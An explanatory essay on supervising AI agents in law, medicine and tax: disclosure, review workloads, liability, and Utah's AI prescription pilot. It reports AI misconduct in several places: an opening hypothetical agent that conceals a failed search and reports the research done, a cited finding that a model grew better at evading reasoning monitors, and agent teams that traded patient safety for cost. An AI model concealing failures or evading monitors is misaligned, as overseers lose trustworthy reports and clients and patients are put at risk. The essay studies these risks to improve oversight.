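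Suppose the database refused to open one appeals court's decisions, so the agent built the motion's argument from other courts' decisions and reported that it had completed the research. Every case in the motion is real, so a partner who opens all of them will find nothing wrong. The agent left out the one sentence the partner needed, which was that the search had failed. Junior lawyers sometimes hide such gaps too, but a partner can question them and learns over the years whose reports to trust.

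The tests compare the new models with OpenAI's previous one, GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how often an agent in a law firm or hospital would fail to report an obstacle. On most other alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, the new models scored about the same as Astra. Still, newer models are not always more open about their failures.

Reading the agent's reasoning is only a partial remedy. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card, which reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A log of each search and each file the agent tried to open is safer evidence, because the surrounding software writes it and not the agent. In the example, the log would include the failed request to the database.

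People overseeing agents seem to depend heavily on visible failures to notice mistakes. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, either because they ran only generic checks or because they misread evidence of the defect.

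The participants were programmers working on short exercises, not licensed professionals with clients, but the result is worrying for law, accounting and medicine, where mistakes are rarely as visible as a bug that crashes a program. A tax return that wrongly deducts an oven looks just like a correct one, and the same is true of a wrong reply about a swollen ankle.

Many organisations nevertheless rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields found that 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. However, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so a reviewer would have much less to reconstruct than after a whole night's work.

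The same paper reports that two systems with almost equal accuracy can need different amounts of review. Their accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and only 29.6% of the other's to bring both to 76% reliability. A firm that compares agents only by accuracy could therefore buy the one that takes more of its lawyers' time.

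### Teams of agents

Splitting work among several AI agents can weaken checking, according to experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). Some firms will split work this way, as in the Oregon State Bar's chatbot example, and may want to have the agents check each other.

In one of them, the researchers asked for a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to do both, to see how far the agents would sacrifice safety to save money. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model.

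The teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with two older models the gaps were only about one and five points.

To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all of these less often than single agents. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours across all the models, 84% of the gap disappeared. They attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each agent does its own part well and treats the safety of the whole as another agent's job.

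Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the system as a whole, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole project, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager agent write a safety specification before dividing up the work.

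A law firm can't assume that its own team of agents will do 59 points worse than a single agent, because the experiments covered only Anthropic's models and the size of the gap varied by task. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the Mythos Preview teams were only three points worse than a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. The sepsis task also measured a choice between safety and cost, which is different from overlooking a mistake.

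An agent that is careful when tested alone may not be equally careful in a team. If one agent finds the cases, another drafts the motion and a third checks the format, each may finish its task correctly without any of them checking whether the cases support the argument. The partner then receives a motion that several agents appear to have reviewed, and has more reason to sign it without opening the cases.

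## What does disclosure change for clients and patients?

Professionals often miss an AI agent's mistakes, so it matters whether clients and patients know that an agent did the work. If they know, they could refuse the AI, negotiate the price or look for errors themselves. The professional might also check more carefully, knowing that the client will be looking. One notice rarely achieves all of this. A line at the bottom of the reply about the swollen ankle might lead the patient to question the advice, but it comes too late for her to stop the AI from reading her record.

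### Who knows, and who wants to know

Few patients think AI has been used in their care. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and only 16% said a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care (Ashoo 2026, *Disclosure Without Control*). Another 37% thought this had never happened, and 46% did not know. In the American Medical Association survey, 72% of doctors were already using AI in their practice. Both figures can be right because a doctor may use AI to summarise research without using it on a particular patient's case. But many patients have probably encountered AI without realising it.

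In the Pew survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them about using AI in their care (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

Companies that buy legal and tax work know little more. Thomson Reuters screened its survey respondents for familiarity with AI, yet 67% of those in corporate legal departments and 60% in corporate tax departments did not know whether their outside firms used AI on their work. A 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC) and the software company Everlaw covered 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries (Everlaw, 2025). ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap* reports that 59% of respondents did not know whether their outside lawyers used generative AI on their matters.

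About three-quarters of respondents to the Thomson Reuters survey thought the firm should start the conversation about AI, and firms and clients largely agreed. Firms may hesitate partly because clients want different things. Around 40% of law and tax firm respondents had received instructions from some clients to use AI and from others not to.

### Choosing whether AI is used

The best evidence that disclosure affects people's choices comes from a New York health system that was testing AI to write up consultations. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients who had experience with such tools. After reading a brief description, 84 consented, but only 57 did after reading a longer one that covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

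So about a quarter of the patients would have agreed, after reading the short notice, to something they refused after reading the long one. Some may have refused because the longer text alarmed them, but 61 of the 103 did not want their data shared with the vendor, a specific objection they could not have raised from a brief notice. The patients were paid volunteers with an average age of 37, so the proportions could differ in an ordinary clinic.

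Disclosure gives people a choice only if they have an alternative. A patient who declines the recording can still see the doctor, who will type the notes. A client who learns about the agent after it has written the motion can only ask the firm to do the work again, probably at the client's expense. A notice alone would not give more control to the 53% of adults in the Pew survey who felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their care (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*).

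### Paying less for AI work

Clients who pay by the hour have good reason to want to know when AI is used. One chief legal officer quoted in *The great AI disconnect* (Warren, 2026) feared that firms would save time with AI but still bill for the hours the task used to take.

So far, knowing that their law firms use AI has not reliably saved clients money. In the ACC survey, 37% of respondents said that some or all of their law firms used generative AI, and 59% of them had seen no clear savings from it. Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real* reports that only 13% noted fewer billable hours, for tasks such as document review. The firms may have kept the savings or may not have saved much time, and a client who knows only that the firm uses AI cannot tell which.

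Disclosure may still help clients bargain. In the same survey, 61% of respondents planned to push for changes in how firms that use AI deliver and price their work. A company that buys 50 similar contracts a year can compare this year's bills with last year's and move its work elsewhere.

### What disclosure does to trust

The main experiment with patients suggests that they think slightly less of professionals for using AI. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Participants read a hypothetical patient's message about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer, and then a reply written by either doctors or GPT-3.5. Whoever wrote it, the reply could be labelled as written by AI, labelled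 as written by a human, or left unlabelled.

Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale:

| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reply over human-written reply | 0.30 points higher | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| AI label against human label | 0.13 points lower | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| AI label against no label | 0.09 points lower | 0.01 to 0.17 |

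Participants therefore liked the AI's writing more than they disliked the label. If the two effects add up, an AI reply labelled as AI would score about 0.21 points higher than an unlabelled doctor's reply. With an AI label, 78% of participants were satisfied, compared with 81% without a label. The study dates from late 2023, and the participants were volunteers who were older and better educated than the members who did not respond. Doctors had checked the AI replies for accuracy, so the result does not show how patients would react to an unchecked draft.

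Other experiments found larger losses of trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments on disclosure in 2025. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who often used AI.

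These percentages cannot be compared directly with the Duke results, because rating a message is different from rating the person who sent it. In a later experiment reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use made people see someone's way of working as less typical, then the person as less committed and less authentic, and finally as less trustworthy. That fits the Duke results, in which patients could like a reply and still be disappointed that their doctor apparently had not written it.

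The AI's role also matters. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients while they watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan. Viewers considered the technician more expert when an AI system automatically monitored the scan than when the technician worked alone or chose to ask the AI for help. But the AI in that study was checking a person's work, whereas a person was supposed to check the AI's work on the overnight motion.

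There is less evidence on how legal clients react. Tang, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Legal Decision-Making*, describes a randomised experiment in which 356 people, most with no legal background, read a case summary with one of four introductions: lawyers did all the work; AI helped; AI helped but had limited accuracy and no human oversight; or AI helped and a human reviewed the result. Tang had collected the data but not yet analysed it, so lawyers who expect to lose clients by disclosing AI use are relying mainly on results from other occupations.

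### Does a notice lead to better checking?

The trust experiments do not show that professionals check more carefully when they have to disclose AI. They plausibly would, since a doctor who expects the patient to read a labelled reply sceptically has a reason to read it closely first. But the label could also make the doctor less careful, if it feels like a warning that passes some of the risk to the patient. Testing this would require planting errors in drafts and comparing how many of the errors doctors catch with and without a label.

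There is also little evidence that a notice helps clients and patients find errors. One participant in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) said an AI label made them "view the information more critically". Reading more critically could help the patient with the swollen ankle, who knows that only one ankle is swollen and might notice that the reply never mentions this. It would do little for the client in the overnight example, who probably could not tell which precedent was missing from the motion.

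Disclosure may also make patients more suspicious without making them better at finding mistakes. The Duke study found no sign that the AI label's effect depended on who had actually written the reply. Participants seem to have rated replies lower because of the label, whatever the text was like. If patients react this way to real messages, a notice could make them doubt good advice as much as bad.

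### Why professionals stay silent

A doctor interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) did not want to tell patients that AI had helped with a medical decision, because telling them might advertise that the doctor was "no better than the computer I sit in front of". The researchers saw this partly as a wish to protect the patient's trust, so professionals can hide their use of AI with fairly good intentions.

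Any rule that leaves disclosure to the professional's judgement, such as a duty to tell clients when AI's role is material to their case, creates a conflict of interest. The lawyer must decide whether the client would care about the use of AI, but may lose the client's trust by telling them. In borderline cases, the lawyer therefore has a reason to conclude that the client would not care, and the client cannot challenge that decision because they never learn of it.

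A common reply is that being found out costs more than disclosing. Schilke and Reimann's results support this, according to their article for the University of Arizona. But disclosure has a certain cost, while hiding costs something only if someone finds out. If disclosure costs d in lost trust, exposure costs h, and the chance of exposure is p, hiding is cheaper on average when:

p × h < d, or p < d ÷ h

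Suppose, hypothetically, that a client's trust in a lawyer falls by 20 points if the lawyer discloses using AI and by 50 if the client finds out another way. Hiding it then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of being found out is below 40%. A chance well below 40% is plausible, since about two-thirds of corporate legal clients do not know whether their firms use AI. The chance is lowest when the work is good, because nobody has a reason to investigate.

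The reply is stronger in some situations. A client who sends the firm work every month has more chances to find out. A professional who lies when asked can also lose much more than trust, as the suspended lawyers did. Larger penalties for hiding AI would raise h, but if the chance of exposure were only 2%, exposure would have to harm the professional more than 50 times as much as disclosure before disclosure became the less harmful choice on average.

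Professionals may also overestimate how badly clients will react to disclosure. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, found that about 66% of workers believed they were allowed to use AI, while 78% of clients said they would permit it. The gap was not statistically significant, and freelancers are not licensed professionals. But in the Thomson Reuters survey, 74% of corporate tax respondents and 54% of corporate legal respondents also wanted their outside firms to use AI. A firm that tells such a client about its agent may lose no trust, although the client may ask for a lower bill.

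### A clause, a notice or an answer

People learn different things from different forms of disclosure. The table uses the overnight motion to compare three common ones.

| | Clause in the engagement letter | Notice on each document | Answer on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the client learns | Before the work starts | When the draft or final motion arrives | When the client asks |
| What the client learns | The firm may use AI on the case | AI helped with this motion | Potentially what the agent did and who checked it |
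| Whether the client can refuse AI | Yes, if the firm offers an alternative | Usually too late for this motion | Only if the client asks early |
| What the client may miss | Whether AI did any particular piece of work | How much AI did, and whether anyone checked it | Everything, if the client never asks |

An engagement letter is the best place to agree on whether the firm can use AI and how it will charge for that work, because the client has not yet committed to anything. But if the letter says only that the firm "may" use AI, like the notice that accountants can give about outside providers, the client can't tell from it whether AI was used on a particular motion.

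Putting a notice on each document alerts readers while they can still look for mistakes. Some patients also prefer repeated disclosure. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* surveyed 54 people. Of these, 24 wanted doctors to ask for consent every time they used AI to take notes, and only six were content to be asked once for all future visits.

The wording of such a notice can easily mislead. The Duke researchers asked participants to rank five versions. The most popular, ranked first by a third of those who answered, said that "Dr. T." wrote the message "with the support of automated tools". That would be a fair description if the doctor had written the reply and used AI to shorten it. If AI wrote the whole reply and the doctor only clicked "send", it would mislead the patient about who had thought about the problem.

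Disclosure on request can be the most informative kind, because clients can keep asking questions until they understand what happened. Answering openly may also protect the relationship. In *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, some clients suspected their counsellors of using AI. Counsellors who acknowledged the suspicion and reassured the client had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject, though they may also have been better counsellors in other ways.

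People have to suspect AI before they ask about it. The Duke participants rated unlabelled replies about the same as replies labelled as human, which suggests that they assumed a person had written the unlabelled ones. Even if the client in the overnight example did ask, the partner could give a sincere but wrong answer if the associate hadn't told the partner about the agent.

### When nearly all work involves AI

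Notices to clients and patients, like those to courts, become less informative as AI spreads. Doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* worried that required notices would overwhelm patients and give doctors more paperwork. A bioinformatician in the same study asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture they use.

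The comparison with sutures works well for minor tools, and many patients seem to agree. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of the patients surveyed considered it important to be told about every use of AI in their care. In focus groups, though, some did not mind if nobody told them about AI that only scheduled appointments. Similarly, Lawrence and colleagues found that 63% of patients in their study were comfortable with AI for routine notes, 43% with AI that supported treatment plans, and 30% with AI that supported diagnosis. Clinics could therefore drop notices about scheduling and keep those about diagnosis without ignoring what most patients want.

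As AI use becomes normal, clients may also lose less trust in professionals who disclose it, though Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether this penalty will fade. If it does, professionals will find it easier to disclose their AI use, but clients will learn less from the disclosure.

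## What would make supervision more than a signature?

Knowing that a person checked an AI agent's work may not make clients and patients any safer. Suppose a clinic gives its nurse 15 seconds to check each AI-drafted reply, and she misses a warning sign in a message about a swollen ankle. She will probably take the blame, although the clinic chose the agent and set the pace.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed well-known accidents with automated systems and described how people can end up blaming a human operator who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

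Laws that require a human reviewer can create the same problem if lawmakers assume the review works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people seem unable to provide the required oversight.

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", from "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to the process to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. But people working with an algorithm can make mistakes they would not make alone, like the radiologists whose accuracy fell when they saw wrong suggestions. The scholars therefore want regulators to make rules for the whole system of people and software.

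### Why one person should still answer

The professional who signs should still be responsible. When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named person who has a licence, a medical board and a malpractice insurer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who contrast this with renewal by AI. With AI, responsibility is spread across the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier requests, a state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service, and each can blame another.

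A licensed person can also refuse. A nurse who could lose her licence for approving messages she hasn't read has a strong reason to tell her manager that she cannot check 80 messages in 20 minutes. The loss of a career would deter most nurses more than an occasional fine deters a company, which may treat the fine as a business expense.

This argument works only if the nurse can refuse without losing her job. Otherwise her licence is at risk whatever she does, and the threat of discipline mainly gives her a reason to hide how little she read. The better approach is to match each person's responsibility to what they control. An English law firm and a prescription service in Utah have tried this in very different ways.

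### Garfield.Law leaves less to supervise

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it has allowed to provide regulated legal services in England and Wales. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. It charges £2 for a polite reminder letter and £50 to file a claim, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK’s First AI-Only Law Firm*.

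The system takes a step only after the client approves it, and it cannot propose case law. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that the firm also gives no advice on the merits of a case. Named solicitors remain responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.

These limits remove much of what a reviewer would otherwise have to check. Nobody needs to check for invented precedents if the system cannot suggest any. The client is also well placed to check the facts in a letter, because a plumber knows which invoice a customer has not paid. But the plumber probably can't tell whether the letter claims the right amount of interest, so the solicitors still have to make sure the system gets the law right.

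Reading every letter would soon become impossible. When Garfield was authorised, it had four solicitors and a barrister in a team of about 15, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If it sent 1,000 letters a day and the four solicitors divided them equally, spending two minutes on each, every solicitor would be reading for more than eight hours a day. As the firm grows, the solicitors can keep real control only by testing the system, deciding what it may do and stopping it when it fails. That should be easier at Garfield, whose founder is a former litigator, than for an employee who signs off a system that somebody else bought.

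The SRA checked the firm's processes for quality, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and the firm planned closer oversight of its first claims. These controls are promising, but they don't measure outcomes. A better measure would be how often debtors or courts find errors in Garfield's claims, compared with claims that people prepare on their own.

### Utah's renewals have produced some numbers

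Utah's pilot goes further because it is designed to reach a stage where no doctor looks at most requests. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew about 190 common medicines for $4 each through an AI service called Doctronic. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as the company keeps to a contract.

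In the design Nonalgorithmic describes, Doctronic's own doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its rules call for a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of the later stages, with a second phase in which the company samples 10% of cases. According to Healthesystems, pharmacists see that AI produced a renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

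Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. The table converts its percentages into the outcome of 100 typical requests.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | About 66 |
| Renew | The first doctor wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | About 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | About 2 |
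| Do not renew | Doctors agreed | About 19 |
| Do not renew | Doctors thought the AI was too cautious | About 9 |

Doctronic has said that its system agrees with doctors 97% of the time. For that figure, a renewal counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The first doctor alone agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Some of the disagreements in the other 9% may reflect ordinary differences between doctors, but 91% is the fairer estimate of what a single reviewer would have approved.

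The doctors also judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice a problem the AI never asked about. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, are safe only with regular blood tests. The researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine found nothing in public materials showing that the system can see those tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing records, and compared the pilot with how clinicians ordinarily renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may not open the record either.

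The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, for January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and someone flagged a safety concern. The summary does not say how many renewals doctors reviewed, but if it was 600, those 13 would be about 2%.

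The company reported no adverse events. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had also heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. At that point it did not have robust evidence of benefits either. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. The absence of reported harm is mildly reassuring, but doctors were still approving every renewal for most of the period it covers.

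The state has expanded without waiting for that review. In October it allowed AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new pilots have outside evaluators. This is better than having a company evaluate its own system.

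### A definition of review, and a limit on workload

On 24 November 2026 Utah's AI office published draft language for a law on AI in clinics. It defines what the California exemption for "read and reviewed" messages leaves open. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. None of the following would count as meaningful review:

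- checking only a sample of the outputs;
- reading an output only once the patient already has it;
- making sure merely that the software worked or that someone filled in every box on a form;
- letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- a review in which the clinician faces too many outputs, or lacks the time or information to assess each one.

A system that acts without such a review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like Doctronic's.

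The last item would probably cover the nurse with 15 seconds for each message. It also makes her workload relevant to whether the clinic complied, so she can bring her manager something better than a general complaint. Green similarly told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*.

"Too many" is hard to enforce without a number. American laboratories have had a numerical limit for decades. Federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 cytology slides, such as Pap smears, in 24 hours. An inspector can easily check such a limit. But a fixed limit on replies would count one about parking the same as one about chest pain, and a nurse who stays under the limit could still skim them.

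A clinic could set its own limit by mixing drafts with known errors into the nurse's queue and reducing the number of messages until she reliably caught the errors. The software would have to keep the planted drafts from reaching patients. Staff may dislike being tested in secret, so the clinic should tell them about the tests and use the results to set workloads, not to punish people.

Longer reviews cost more. If a nurse costs the clinic $60 an hour, a two-minute review of a message costs $2 and a 15-second review costs 25 cents. At 80 messages a day, the longer reviews add $140 to the clinic's daily costs. A clinic that cannot afford this could let the agent draft only messages that need little checking.

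### Sampling at a stated error rate

Random sampling takes less work than reviewing everything. A firm first decides what error rate it can accept, then checks enough of the agent's work to find out whether the rate is higher. By the rule of three, even if 250 reviews found no errors, the error rate in that group of medicines could still be as high as 1.2%. A state that wanted to rule out a rate above 0.5% would need about 600 reviews with no errors.

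Sampling can help a firm decide whether to keep using an agent, but it does little for people whose cases aren't in the sample. If 1% of Doctronic's renewals were unsafe, ten in every 1,000 would be unsafe. A 10% sample would include one of those ten on average, and there is about a one in three chance that it would include none. This is a good reason for Utah's draft to exclude sampling from meaningful review, but it doesn't mean firms should stop sampling.

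Checking a sample of the agent's work may be enough when mistakes are minor and correctable. If Garfield sends a reminder about an invoice that the customer paid yesterday, an apology fixes most of the harm. Sampling is harder to justify when a mistake could leave a patient on a heart medicine they should have stopped taking, because the harm may not be reversible.

### Records that do not expose the client

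To check an agent's work, or to prove later that somebody checked it, people need records. A useful record lists what the agent searched for, opened and failed to open, and then which person checked which source. The audit documentation rules require something close to this, and the settlement with the Hanna debt collection firm required software that logged each lawyer's access to a file. Utah's draft adds a record for the institution. A hospital would have to state in writing:

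- which version of each AI tool it runs, and how much the tool does before a clinician decides;
- which patients it uses the tool on;
- who may act on the output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it;
- who hears about a failure, and who answers for it.

The version matters because vendors change their systems. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had considered some refusals too cautious. Based on the table above, approving more renewals could help up to nine patients in 100, but it could also add to the two in 100 whose renewals neither doctor accepted. The first five months of reviews cover the system before any such change.

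According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, Utah's pilot agreement relieves Doctronic of a clinic's usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it to the patient. A patient harmed in the pilot may therefore struggle to find out what the AI asked and what it concluded.

Detailed logs create risks of their own. In the overnight motion example, a full log would contain the associate's instructions, parts of the client's file and every argument that the agent tried and abandoned. The other side would want to read it. Legal privilege may protect most of it, but a firm may have to reveal some of the contents to prove that it supervised the agent properly. In a clinic, the log is another copy of the patient's private information that could be stolen.

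A firm can reduce this risk by keeping two records. A short one would show which associate opened each cited case, when, and whether the case supported the point. The firm could probably show this to a judge without revealing its strategy. Fewer people would have access to the full log, which the firm would delete on a set date. Some errors surface years later, after the firm has deleted the log needed to explain them, but firms already face that trade-off with their other files.

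No record proves that a person thought about what they opened, and some records are false or incomplete. BF Borgers invented its approvals, and the logs in the Reddy case did not cover images on another server. Records are most useful when somebody outside the team periodically compares them with the work.

### Duties on the firms that choose the system

Utah's draft would also divide legal responsibility. If a clinician acted on an AI output that turned out to be wrong, a court would presume that the clinician met the standard of care, unless the system had displayed information that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

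In the ankle example, the presumption would not protect a nurse who overlooked a symptom in the patient's own message. It probably would protect her if the agent's summary had left out a recent operation, and the hospital and the vendor would then be the obvious parties to sue.

Whoever controls a system that acts before any clinician reviews its output would be liable for malpractice, as a health care provider is. If several parties control the system, a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The article *Humans Outside the Loop* similarly proposes shifting liability from the people who use AI to those who build and deploy it.

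The phrase "reasonably detectable" is the weak point, because juries will decide what it means. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic reports, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Without AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. That share rose to 72.9% when an AI system had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants also learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms. A doctor's liability for the same mistake could therefore depend on how well the hospital's software performs and whether the jury learns about its performance.

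In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. The nurse could likewise read the patient's message before the draft appears. That would take a little longer, but she would have her own explanation for the swelling before she saw the agent's.

Wider liability also has drawbacks for clinics. A small clinic that could owe a patient the full damages may avoid useful tools, or buy only from large vendors that can afford to share the risk.

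### Inspectors and insurers

Most punishments for unreviewed work came after somebody complained, but inspection could find problems earlier. Before approving a pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sends the proposal to outside reviewers and tries to make the product fail in a demonstration, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. In England, Garfield's approval took eight months, the Law Gazette reports.

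An inspector has to know the work and be independent of the company. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing Utah's AI prescription pilot. The state's medical licensing board learned about the pilot from the news, and 11 of its members asked the state to halt it. Officials refused, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that doctors were still checking every refill (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). The two sides have since set up a working group.

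In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) objects that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate and promise to study performance later. He proposes licensing clinical AI, with common national standards for competence and continued monitoring. Licensing would be slower, and regulators would first have to agree on what competence means for a system that can pass doctors' exams and still invent facts.

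Inspectors also need reports of near misses, such as an unsafe renewal that a doctor stopped. These reports are the best early warning available because they can reveal a problem before anyone is harmed. A presentation by the State of Utah lists the lack of standard near-miss reporting among the gaps in regulation.

Insurers could demand logs, workload limits or a planted-error test without a new law. They have a reason to, because they pay for firms' mistakes, and they could charge careful firms less. English law firms must carry a minimum level of insurance, and Utah's AI office asks applicants for their policies. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

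But an insurer cares about errors that become claims. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not worked out whether companies like Doctronic are liable, mostly because few people have sued. Doctronic's terms of service also cap damages and require individual arbitration. Those terms reduce what the insurer expects to pay, so it has less reason to insist on better checking.

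### Can software check the agent's work?

Software can take over some checks completely. A program can look up each citation in a database, or compare each figure in a tax return with its receipt, and be as accurate on the 600th item as on the first. These checks have definite answers and rarely fail for the same reasons as the agent that wrote the text.

A second AI system that reads the first one's work is less dependable, because the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 5% of its letters, and a checker normally catches 80% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, 1% of the letters go out wrong. Now suppose half of the errors arise because a document is missing from the file that both systems read. The checker catches none of those, and the total rises to 3%:

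- **Errors from the missing document:** 2.5%, all of which get through.
- **Other errors:** 2.5%, of which a fifth, or 0.5%, get through.

A good checker needs access to something the agent did not use, such as the pharmacy's records or the patient's blood tests. A checker from another company would not solve this if it read the same incomplete file, and a person could miss the error for the same reason. Doctronic's second doctor was a separate, licensed reviewer, but worked from the same answers the AI had collected.

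Two systems built on the same model may also share gaps in knowledge or misread a clause in the same way. In the experiments on teams of agents, asking the agents to review one another did not reliably make the result safer. A sensible compromise is for a person to examine everything the AI checker flags and a random sample of what it passes, because a reviewer who sees only the flagged work will never learn what the checker misses.

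### Who pays for more checking

Extra supervision makes services more expensive, and some clients cannot pay. Ten minutes of a solicitor's time at £180 an hour costs £30, which would raise the price of Garfield's £2 letter to £32. If a solicitor had to read every letter, a plumber chasing a £90 debt may not send one at all. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, made this argument when he said regulators could not "pull up the drawbridge" on innovations that might help people who struggle to get legal services.

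State officials defend the Utah pilot in similar terms, saying it can cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve doctors in rural areas (Fortune, 2026). A patient who runs out of blood-pressure medicine because the nearest doctor is two hours away also suffers harm, and no disciplinary body will hear about it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, replies that a renewal often requires individual judgement about side effects, overdue tests and new medicines. A cheap renewal may also replace the visit at which a doctor would have noticed a change.

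The access argument is strongest if the people who use these services would otherwise have gone without help. Low prices and repeat customers can't show that. Utah could ask each patient when they last saw a doctor and whether they had already missed a dose, then compare the answers with the number of unsafe renewals.

Even if the answers are encouraging, a low price is a poor reason to make people give up their legal remedies. Doctronic's patients pay $4 and accept terms that say they have no doctor-patient relationship with the service. Utah's agreement preserves their legal remedies, but those terms may make them hard to use. The draft law would bar future agreements of this kind from waiving malpractice liability. That might raise the price of a renewal slightly, but patients would have someone to hold responsible.
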